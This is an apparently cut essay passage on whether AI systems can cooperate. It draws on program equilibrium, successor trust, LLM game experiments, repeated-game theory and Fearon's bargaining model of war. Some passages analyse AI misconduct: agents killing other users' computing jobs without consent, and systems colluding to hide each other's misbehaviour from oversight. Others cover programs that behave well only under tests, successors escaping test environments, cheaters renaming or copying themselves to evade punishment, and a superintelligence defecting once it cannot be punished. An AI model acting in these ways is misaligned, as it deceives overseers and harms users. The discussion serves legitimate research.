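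The second proof needs a slightly stronger formal system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. PrudentBot can prove that the search fails only by assuming that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods such as "DefectBot cooperates", which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself.

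Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is always wise. An opponent who understood program games might choose at random among CooperateBot, a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, a third that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. PrudentBot would exploit CooperateBot, so the second program would defect against it. Whether to exploit a harmless-looking program therefore depends on who is likely to have written it.

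### Simulation with a way out

Oesterheld's own 2019 solution returns to simulation but uses randomness to stop the endless loop. With a small probability, say 1%, the program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two copies meet, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. Each simulated program has a 1% chance of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain ends after 99 simulations on average. Each program then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated, until both real programs cooperate. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates 1% of the time, so DefectBot gets 5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 1.04 on average, far less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

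A lower chance of cooperating outright gives defectors less to exploit but makes the chain longer. At 0.1%, DefectBot would get only 1.004, but the average chain would have 999 simulations. Oesterheld agreed with Filan that this is somewhat wasteful and suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the steps.

A simulating program and a proof-searching program can also cooperate with each other, so the two sides would not have to agree beforehand on a method. Suppose the proof-searching program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". That is easy to prove about the simulating program, because it either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's simulated move.

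Cooperation gets harder with three or more players. Suppose that Alice's program defects occasionally and at random, and that stopping her requires Bob and Carol to punish her together. If their programs simulate hers with separate random numbers, Bob's simulation may show her defecting while Carol's shows her cooperating. Bob then punishes her alone, which may not be enough. Giving all the programs the same random numbers solves this problem, but somebody has to supply those numbers.

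### What outcomes become possible

In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet studied two-player games in which each player can either choose a commitment device, whose move depends on the device the other player chose, or decline to commit and play the original game. They proved that, with suitable devices, an equilibrium can give the players any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is 1.

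Mutual cooperation meets this condition, but so do much less fair arrangements. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and the second gets 3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second's program will defect if the first submits any other program, leaving the first with 1. The first would lose by refusing as long as the second cooperated more than one time in three.

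Game theorists often present such theorems as good news, but Oesterheld has mixed feelings because a player can get almost any payoff above the worst that others can inflict. The players must also settle on one of many equilibria. If A's program accepts only one division and B's accepts only another, each may punish the other. One proposed remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the programs play that leaves no player worse off than it would otherwise have been.

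Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If B submits DefectBot, A can earn at most 1 whatever it submits, so it may as well submit DefectBot too. But offering to cooperate is less risky here than in a stag hunt, where a player that cooperates alone gets less than it would by defecting. CliqueBot gets 1 against DefectBot, the same as DefectBot would, so a player loses nothing by offering to cooperate on those terms. Cooperation can still fail if the players offer different terms.

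### Trusting a successor

A self-modifying system faces a similar question when it is about to replace itself. In *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, Slepnev argued that trusting a successor and trusting another agent are the same problem. In both cases, a system has to establish that something as complex as itself will serve its goals, but it cannot work out everything the other will do. Slepnev concluded that a system might as well evaluate a proposed self-modification with the code it uses to play games against others. If so, neither problem can be much easier than the other.

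The argument grew out of a toy model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. A program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those accept, and so on forever. Otherwise it is a loser. Slepnev matched three simple rules for accepting successors to strategies in the prisoner's dilemma.

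| Rule for accepting a successor | Matching strategy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Accept none | Always defect | X can never improve |
| Accept only exact copies | CliqueBot | Any change to the code disqualifies Y |
| Accept Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner | Simulating the opponent | X rejects even its own copy |

The last rule fails because X would have to prove that it is a winner. To do that, X must show that any successor it proves to be a winner really is one. This requires proving that Peano arithmetic is trustworthy, which can't be done within Peano arithmetic.

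FairBot's trick suggests a fourth rule, under which X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that "X is a winner" implies "Y is a winner". This rule makes X accept every loser. Suppose Y says no to chocolate. If X accepted Y, X would be a loser, and the implication would be true because "X is a winner" would be false. The implication is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable, so X accepts Y. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof lets two FairBots cooperate, but here it leads X to accept a losing successor.

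Slepnev's working rule is that X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. Losing in one step means refusing chocolate, losing in two means accepting a program that refuses it, and so on. X accepts chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. Any Y that it accepts therefore cannot lose in one step either, which means that X cannot lose in two, and the same argument applies to every larger number of steps. The rule lets X accept itself, many modified versions of itself, and every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner.

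The model gives good reason to think that trusting a successor and trusting a stranger require the same logical tools, but it doesn't show that they are equally hard in practice. Programs in the model can tell instantly whether any statement is provable, and a successor only has to say yes to chocolate. A system can also design its successor's goals, but not a stranger's. Still, any deal with a self-modifying system involves both problems. If A can replace itself tomorrow, B has to trust whatever A will become, and A can't assure B of much about that unless A can trust its own successor.

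### Tests with programs and language models

Early tournaments showed how hard it was to write a program that could interpret another's code. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three programs in a 2013 LessWrong contest ignored their opponents' code and played at random. The organisers of a 2014 follow-up gave the programs a safe way to simulate one another. Oesterheld recalls that many entries in an early tournament just checked whether the opponent's code contained a certain word, and that the winner included such words in its own code but defected anyway.

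Language models can read code much better than those programs could. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters, so that an agent can respond to a model's reading of its opponent's code without needing a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84.2% when every name in the code was scrambled.

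They then had agents running on the open-weight model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent wrote a program that played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. The program received the opponent's code as it played. Before writing the next version, the agent could see the opponent's last program and the scores. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents rewrote their strategies, but the goals in their instructions stayed fixed.

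The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less later. The agents kept adapting, though, and a model acting as judge classed only 9.9% of the strategic responses after the first stage as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents gradually replaced elaborate code with variants of tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move.

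Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which types of agent would spread if the more successful ones became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. The experiment is weak evidence for program equilibrium specifically, because each match had ten rounds and tit for tat can support cooperation without reading any code.

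Glass used a game without repeated rounds or code, in which a dictator has 60 units and either keeps them all or splits them equally with a recipient. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and judged what the dictator's strategy implied. Each of the nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. Payoffs grew with the logarithm of the amount received, so the first units mattered most.

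| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with this strategy | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who cooperate too freely | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Treat recipients as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never share | 40.4 |

The other four strategies were also conditional and scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

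The payoffs favoured sharing, since the recipient gained about five times what the dictator gave up. Mirror also relied on the judge, a language model. When two Mirrors meet, their rule allows both sharing and not sharing, as with FairBot. Nothing in the documents breaks the tie, and the judge chose sharing. But a population of Selfish players is still a Nash equilibrium, because no newcomer can get a Selfish player to share.

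The second and third strategies in the table punished each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish players, and Chivalry takes from anyone who takes from Generous. Both are willing to cooperate and each can read the other's code, but they fail to cooperate because they disagree about how to treat a third party.

The November 2026 study by Duclaux and colleagues is the closest to the original theory. They wrote eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and a length-limited FairBot, to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. The team used the proof checker Lean to establish what each pair would do, except for two pairs whose outcome depends on an open question in logic. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of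 Lean.

With full access to each other's code, the eight programs had three groups of equilibria: one with certain cooperation, one with certain defection, and one in which both sides cooperated 11 times in 18. FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. In simulations where programs with above-average scores became more common, every population ended in full cooperation, although defection was also an equilibrium. The result held up fairly well under different assumptions. Full cooperation emerged in 97.5% of populations with a larger library of ten programs, and in 95.9% when the simulations assumed the opposite answer to the open question.

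They also gave the programs incomplete information about their opponents. They measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removed, and caution as the confidence a program needed before cooperating. When programs needed 80% confidence, raising transparency from 0.47 to 0.48 changed the result from only defection to full cooperation in every simulated population. Programs that needed certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

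It is hard to say how this threshold would carry over to real AI systems. The simulated programs only had to work out which of eight known programs they were facing, while a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can prove much about them. If the threshold does carry over, cooperation above it would help people in some cases and harm them in others. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly worried about collusion, for example when one AI system is supposed to report another's misbehaviour and the two cooperate by keeping quiet. People would want to keep the systems below the threshold there.

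### Is the code on display the code that runs?

All these results assume that players see the real programs. A commenter on *Self-modification as a game theory problem* raised the objection that an agent can fake any source code it hands over.

A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues covers the case where each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. If neither player randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection, so reading each other's code does not help the players cooperate.

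Imperfect checks can still be useful, as they were for Alice. A could show B a copy of CliqueBot but secretly run DefectBot. A would do worse on average by cheating this way than by running CliqueBot, as long as B's inspection catches the switch more than half the time and always passes honest programs.

Testing a program's behaviour without seeing its code is a particularly weak form of inspection. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can make its program behave well on every test input and badly elsewhere, so tests deter cheating only if the program cannot tell them from the real interaction.

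A system can check its own successor more easily than it can check an unrelated system. As another commenter replied, it can build the successor inside a virtual machine and examine it in detail, so nobody can swap the code. However, reading the code does not reveal everything the successor will do, and a successor more capable than its builder might recognise the test environment or break out of it.

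The simplest solution for two strangers is to have a third party run both programs. In the tournaments and in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the organisers ran the submitted code, so no player could show one program and run another. A data-centre operator or a regulator might do the same for AI systems owned by different companies, as long as both sides trusted that third party and neither side could act through another system it controlled. Superintelligent rivals might have nobody to fill that role.

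Slepnev proposed that such rivals merge their values, much as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Both systems would watch the construction of a joint successor, gradually hand over their resources to it, and then shut down. Neither would need to read the other's code, but they would still have to agree on how much weight to give each side's goals, which might require them to reveal private information about their strength. The commenter who had raised the objection also pointed out that either system could gain by staying on while the other shut down. Transferring the resources in small steps reduces that danger, because the joint successor would control nearly everything by the time of the shutdown, and a system that stayed on would have little left to fight with.

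## What keeps cooperation going once it has begun?

Two systems that cannot read each other's code may still cooperate if they expect to meet again. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the usual payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0. After each round, they play another with probability δ. Game theorists call δ the discount factor, and also use it to measure patience, or how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now.

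The harshest way to enforce cooperation is permanent retaliation, or grim trigger. Both systems cooperate until one of them defects, and from then on both defect forever. A system that keeps cooperating expects a total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later one, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

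3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. A system that betrays gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round. The gain and loss are equal when δ is 0.5, because there is then one later round on average.

The threat is believable because, after a betrayal, each system expects the other to defect and can do no better than defect itself. But the threat works only if the systems don't know when the game will end. If both knew that round 100 was the last, they would defect in it, since no later round would remain in which to punish them. Cooperating in round 99 would then have no effect on round 100, so they would defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

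### What the folk theorem promises

The result about permanent retaliation is a special case of the folk theorem in game theory. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of the theorem in *CoopEval*. If every player prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of the one-shot game, the players can sustain that outcome in the repeated game when δ is high enough, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone.

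The theorem does not promise that they will reach that outcome, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium, as it is in program games.

It also doesn't rule out lopsided deals like the one between Oesterheld's two programs. Suppose A cooperates in every round and B only in every other round, so that A averages 1.5 per round and B averages 4. If either breaks the pattern, both defect forever. With δ at 0.9, A is most tempted to defect in a round when B is due to cooperate. Defecting then would bring A a discounted total of 14, while keeping to the pattern brings it about 15.8, so the arrangement lasts.

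### How self-modification weakens a norm

Cooperation of this kind lasts only if the systems can detect betrayals, punish them, and recognise one another from one round to the next, and if they give enough weight to future rounds. The threshold of 0.5 assumes that detection, punishment and recognition all work perfectly, and it rises when detection or punishment gets weaker.

| Change to the basic game | Lowest δ at which cooperation lasts |
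|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The victim notices half of all betrayals | 0.67 |
| The victim notices one betrayal in ten | 0.91 |
| Punishment leaves the cheater with 2.5 per round, not 1 | 0.80 |
| Punishment ends after three rounds | 0.54 |
| Punishment ends after two rounds | 0.62 |
| Punishment ends after one round | None is high enough |

Self-modification can make betrayal harder to detect. Miller and colleagues imagine a group of systems that agree to limit how far they will change their goals, including a paperclip maximiser that promises to keep at least half its weight on paperclips. It could go below half to please one neighbour, in a way only that neighbour could observe. They think such agreements are still somewhat more stable than ordinary ones, because a goal change usually has to be visible to be worth making. Frequent code changes also make betrayal harder to identify, because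 if a partner behaves badly the day after an update, the victim may not be able to tell whether the cause was betrayal or a bug.

The bottom row of the table covers a system that cheats and then makes itself trustworthy again. Suppose A defects and gains 2. B defects in the next round, and A loses 2δ. A then rewrites itself to value keeping its promises and shows B the change, and they go back to cooperating. Since 2δ is less than 2 for any δ below 1, A still gains overall by its original goals, however patient it is.

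A may not believe a threat from B never to forgive it, because once A has really changed, B also loses 2 in every round in which it holds the grudge. B could more believably demand that A, even after rewriting its goals, cooperate for one round while B defects. B has every reason to insist on this, since it would get 5 instead of 3. A would get 0 instead of 3. Because that loss comes a round later, it is discounted to 3δ, which is still more than A gained by cheating if δ is above two thirds.

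The cheater's plan also works only if its repair convinces B. An edit to an instruction file is too easy to undo to be convincing, so a bad reputation should still harm current language-model agents. The idealised agents that Miller and colleagues have in mind can make lasting changes, so they can lose their reputations without lasting harm.

A cheater can escape punishment by changing its name. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, point out that AI systems often deal with others anonymously or through intermediaries, and that their owners can retrain them or deploy them through shells that hide who is accountable. The usual defence is to distrust newcomers, though this also penalises honest ones. If every newcomer faces two rounds of mutual defection before anyone cooperates with it, a cheater gains nothing by renaming itself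 instead of accepting a two-round punishment, and cooperation lasts if δ is at least 0.62.

Copying makes it unclear whom to punish. If a system runs a thousand copies of itself and its partner punishes only the copy that cheated, the system can delete that copy and carry on with the rest. The partner could punish all the copies, but then it would have to know which agents are copies, and a single faulty copy would get all the others punished.

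Self-modification can also make a system give less weight to future rounds. Suppose δ would otherwise be 0.8, but before each new round there is a 40% chance that a successor with unrelated goals will replace the system. Its effective δ is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just too low for even the threat of permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation. A system that preserves its goals from one version to the next avoids this problem, so its partners have a reason to want its goals to be stable.

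### When one side can no longer be punished

In the table, a system that would still get 2.5 per round while being punished for cheating needs a δ of at least 0.8 to keep cooperating. If it would get 3 or more, at least as much as it gets from cooperating, the punishment would not deter it, however much it cared about the future. A system that grows much stronger than its partners may end up in this position.

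Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, applied this reasoning to people and advanced AI. They considered three ways greater intelligence might lead a system to treat people well: it might benefit from doing so, it might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that people could not count on any of these without designing the system for it.

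Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox's view that cooperation for gain depends on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward, which people may lack over a superintelligence. According to LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), a summary that Fox helped to write, such cooperation works only between agents of roughly equal power. People who start by cooperating for gain sometimes come to care about others for their own sake, but the summary describes this as unlikely in a powerful AI system, which has reason to guard its goals.

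A system that really changed its goals to win trust while it was weak will keep cooperating after it becomes strong, but one that behaved well only because it benefited will stop when the benefit ends.

Cannon agrees that people should design benevolence into such systems, but doubts some of the argument. Fox had used people's treatment of horses to illustrate the limits of cooperation for gain, and Cannon responds that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. That is a weak reply to this point, because horses did not gain any new means of rewarding or punishing people. People came to care about animals, which is another route to benevolence, but one that Fox and Shulman thought an AI system would probably not take by itself. Cannon also asks whether a system so inflexible that it never adjusted its goals would deserve to be called superintelligent, but a system can be very flexible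 about how it pursues a goal without ever giving up the goal.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that systems that might win a conflict but can't be sure of it are less dangerous than an analysis of all-powerful ones suggests, because a lower chance of success also means less motive to fight. Suppose a system values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and continued cooperation at 40. It gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is above 40%. If people can credibly promise it a share worth 60, the chance has to be above 60%. So a system may go on cooperating for some time after it becomes the stronger side, if it gets enough out of the arrangement.

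Miller and colleagues suggest that even the strongest system on Earth could expect to meet equals elsewhere in the universe eventually, and that how it had treated life on Earth would be evidence to them of its goals. This protection is weak, since it depends on distant strangers finding out what happened here and caring about it.

### Systems trained as if the world were fixed

All of this assumes that the systems understand that others will react to what they do. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the usual way of building AI leaves this out, and that a superintelligence built this way is unlikely to cooperate. They call this approach solipsistic because it treats each system as if it were alone in the world. Developers train a model on a fixed body of text, adjust it with a fixed reward model, and measure it on benchmarks that don't respond to what it does. This approach treats the system's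 surroundings as independent of its behaviour, assumes they will be much the same after release as in training, and treats other agents as patterns to predict.

Once developers deploy a system, other agents adapt to it. Suppose a system learns from records of the prisoner's dilemma in which its partners always cooperated. Based on those records, defecting is worth 5, so the system defects. Its partners then stop cooperating, and it gets 1. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the faster the pattern disappears. In their larger example, three competing AI reservation services in San Francisco make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables, even though every system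 has done well by its own measure.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a capable system could sustain cooperation just by predicting how the others will adapt. No past data can describe a world that contains the new system, other agents may change their behaviour because they know it is predicting them, and the number of possible combinations of responses is enormous. They add that people would not accept arrangements imposed by a machine, even one that predicted everything correctly, unless they could contest them.

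Another objection is that competition will solve the problem, because users and regulators will abandon uncooperative systems. They reply that competition favours cooperation only under certain conditions, largely those listed above: repeated contact, identifiable partners, reputation and punishment. Competition also needs enough time to work before the damage builds up. They think AI deployment often fails to meet these conditions, and note that pricing systems have learned to cooperate at customers' expense by keeping prices high.

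The argument is a convincing reason to doubt that good results in training will carry over to a world of other adapting systems, but it is less convincing as a prediction that capable systems won't cooperate with each other. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the whole process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, which can include competition between individuals. A system could therefore keep every bargain it made and still fail to meet their standard for cooperation.

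Their argument also implies less about systems that continue to learn after release, since a system that defects and gets 1 instead of 5 has the evidence it needs to correct its mistake. The correction may come too late, because a partner using permanent retaliation would never give it a second chance. A model trained on a fixed body of human writing was also trained on a great deal of material about reciprocity, retaliation and trust, but experiments are needed to determine how well it can apply that material.

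### Which mechanisms restored cooperation in tests

Tewolde and colleagues put six language models through four games in which self-interested play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would.

| Game | What the players decide | All cooperate | All defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate or defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| Traveler's dilemma | Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper one takes most of the profit | 5 each | 2 each |
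| Trust game | An investor may hand over $4 more to a partner who quadruples it, and the partner may share the proceeds or keep them | 10 each | 4 each |
| Public goods game | Three players may pay into a pot that grows by half and is then split equally | 1.5 each | 1 each |

In the traveler's dilemma, both sellers would do well at $5, but a seller who drops to $4 while the other stays at $5 earns $6. The same temptation exists at $4 and $3, so sellers who reason it through end up at $2.

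The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). Stronger models have since replaced them. Each had instructions to maximise its own points, and the prompts gave the moves neutral labels so that the models could not recognise a game by its usual wording. The models could not alter their own goals or code.

When the models played each game only once, with no mechanism to support cooperation, the newer ones defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money about 80% of the time.

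The researchers then added four mechanisms that make cooperation a reasonable choice for a selfish player. Under repetition, the same players met repeatedly, with δ set to 0.8. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's recent record. One version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others. Under mediation, players could hand their move to a mediator whose rules everyone knew in advance. Under contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

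The scores below are averages over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
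| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by betraying and then loses 1 per round under permanent retaliation, so the threshold for δ is again 0.5. The δ of 0.8 was well above this threshold, so the theory allowed full cooperation. The models fell short partly because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, before anyone had given them a reason to. Changing δ to 0.7 or 0.9 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma made little difference, which suggests that the models were following a general idea of reciprocity more than calculating the value of future rounds.

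Of the mechanisms tested, reputation best fits a world of many AI systems that seldom meet the same partner twice, but it worked worst. The models cooperated less when they saw more of a partner's history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, as a norm would require. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Among agents like these, a defector would gain by taking a new name, and even an agent with a good record might. The experiment did not allow renaming, so its results may overstate how well reputation would work where renaming is possible.

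Mediation and contracts work by changing the one-shot game. A mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate their moves to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player then never loses by delegating. A contract could require anyone who defects alone in the prisoner's dilemma to pay the other player 1.5. The lone defector would then get 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating, and the victim would get 1.5 instead of 0. This makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. One good proposal was often enough, because the other players usually recognised it and voted for it.

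However, contracts did not divide the gains evenly. When all the models were equally common, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude could be too generous under contracts.

The models usually justified their choices by their own interests, which suggests that selfish systems can cooperate. They had also learned mostly from fixed data and still found the cooperative strategies, which is evidence against a strong reading of the solipsism argument. But their self-interested reasoning also means that their cooperation depended on the mechanism. Someone has to run the mediator and collect the payments, and in the experiment the researchers did. Rival systems with no authority over them could rely only on repetition and reputation, unless they could read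 each other's code or build an enforcer they both trusted.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Even when agents have little to gain from betraying each other, they can fail to cooperate because they don't pay attention to one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a group of users with a team of agents, one for each user. The users wanted different things from a shared resource, but compromise was possible. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

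In one setting, researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers tried to get their fixes into a shared codebase before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so fitting one in meant moving another patient. The table shows results for the two Claude models. The budget and codebase scores are percentages of the best achievable value, and the clinic score is the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The team agents could send messages to each other.

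| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Codebase | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user in each group made a special request. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

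Some of the failures looked like conflict. When agents shared the computing budget, those running GPT and Qwen killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, because the agents often removed less valuable work. Groups of agents that respect others' property may therefore do worse, at least when nobody else is setting priorities.

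Most of the failures were more like neglect than betrayal. When four agents shared the budget, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents did anything at all. With sixteen agents, only 10% and 25% did. In the personal-assistant setting, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the final order in at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order. But that agent had the message in front of it when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of those runs. Threats of retaliation would not help here, because the agent had not decided to betray anyone.

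Simple rules often helped, but the right rule depended on the setting. When the researchers reran failed personal-assistant cases, blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the cases with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5. Giving one agent sole power to place the order did no better than simply rerunning the case. But in the computing-budget setting, adding a lead agent improved results for teams of every size. At the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers, and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's.

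The single agent resembles the joint successor in a value merger because it serves everyone's goals and has no rival to bargain with. Its better results lend some support to the objection, discussed by Trivedi and colleagues, that many interacting systems fail in more ways than one well-designed system does. They reply that even a single system must deal with people, institutions and other machines once released, and that nothing can make up for its mistakes if it is subtly wrong.

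The comparison is only suggestive for rival systems. The users in the experiment did not have to agree on how much weight the single agent should give each of them, whereas the parties to a merger would. The agents also worked on one task at a time and carried no reputations from one run to the next, so the experiment shows how well they coordinate without a history. The clinic result suggests that a team of separate agents can match a single agent if they all follow the same good procedure, but the researchers supplied that procedure.

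## Why would rational systems fight when fighting costs them all?

Both optimistic and pessimistic answers to this question appear in the comments under *Self-modification as a game theory problem*. Alexey Turchin, who had objected that an agent can fake its source code, thought the problem would get worse as agents became more capable, because they would find it harder to prove their values to each other. "Any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war with each other," Turchin wrote. He made an exception only for copies of the same code, and thought even they could cheat.

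Slepnev took the optimistic view that two rational systems would divide the stakes according to how they expected a war to go, instead of fighting. If their expectations differed, at least one of them had a false belief that was harming it. Slepnev didn't know how they would arrange the trade when messages can be faked, but expected superintelligences to find a way because both would gain.

A third commenter pointed out that political scientists had already studied this disagreement. Their models treat states as single rational agents with definite goals, so the results apply more easily to the idealised AI systems of game theory than to language-model agents.

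### The deals that beat a war

Wars are costly, yet they recur. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used a simple model to show why this is puzzling. A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B wins it otherwise, and the war costs them c_A and c_B. On average, A gets p − c_A from fighting and B gets 1 − p − c_B. Any peaceful division that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B is therefore better for both than fighting.

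Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Slepnev's proposal, a 60–40 split, is in the middle of this bargaining range. The range is as wide as the two costs added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. If war cost each side 0.3, both would prefer any split that gave A between 0.3 and 0.9.

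To explain a war, we therefore have to show why the two sides failed to find one of the deals that both preferred to fighting. It is not enough that one side expected to gain from the war, or that no authority was there to stop it.

Fearon's result needs only three assumptions. There is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. The two sides can divide the stakes as finely as they want.

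### What each side knows and hides

Conflicting estimates of who would win can eliminate the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B thinks its own chance is 0.5. If fighting would cost each side 0.1 of what is at stake, A will not accept less than 0.7 and B will not accept less than 0.4. Together they require 1.1, which is more than there is to divide.

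Slepnev replied that one of them must be mistaken. Fearon goes further, arguing that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means that at least one knows something the other doesn't. Each should therefore also distrust its own estimate. Both could gain by pooling what they know, so we need to explain why they don't.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. If Russia had known this too, it might have conceded more over Korea and Manchuria. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and a state that reveals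 its war plans makes them less useful.

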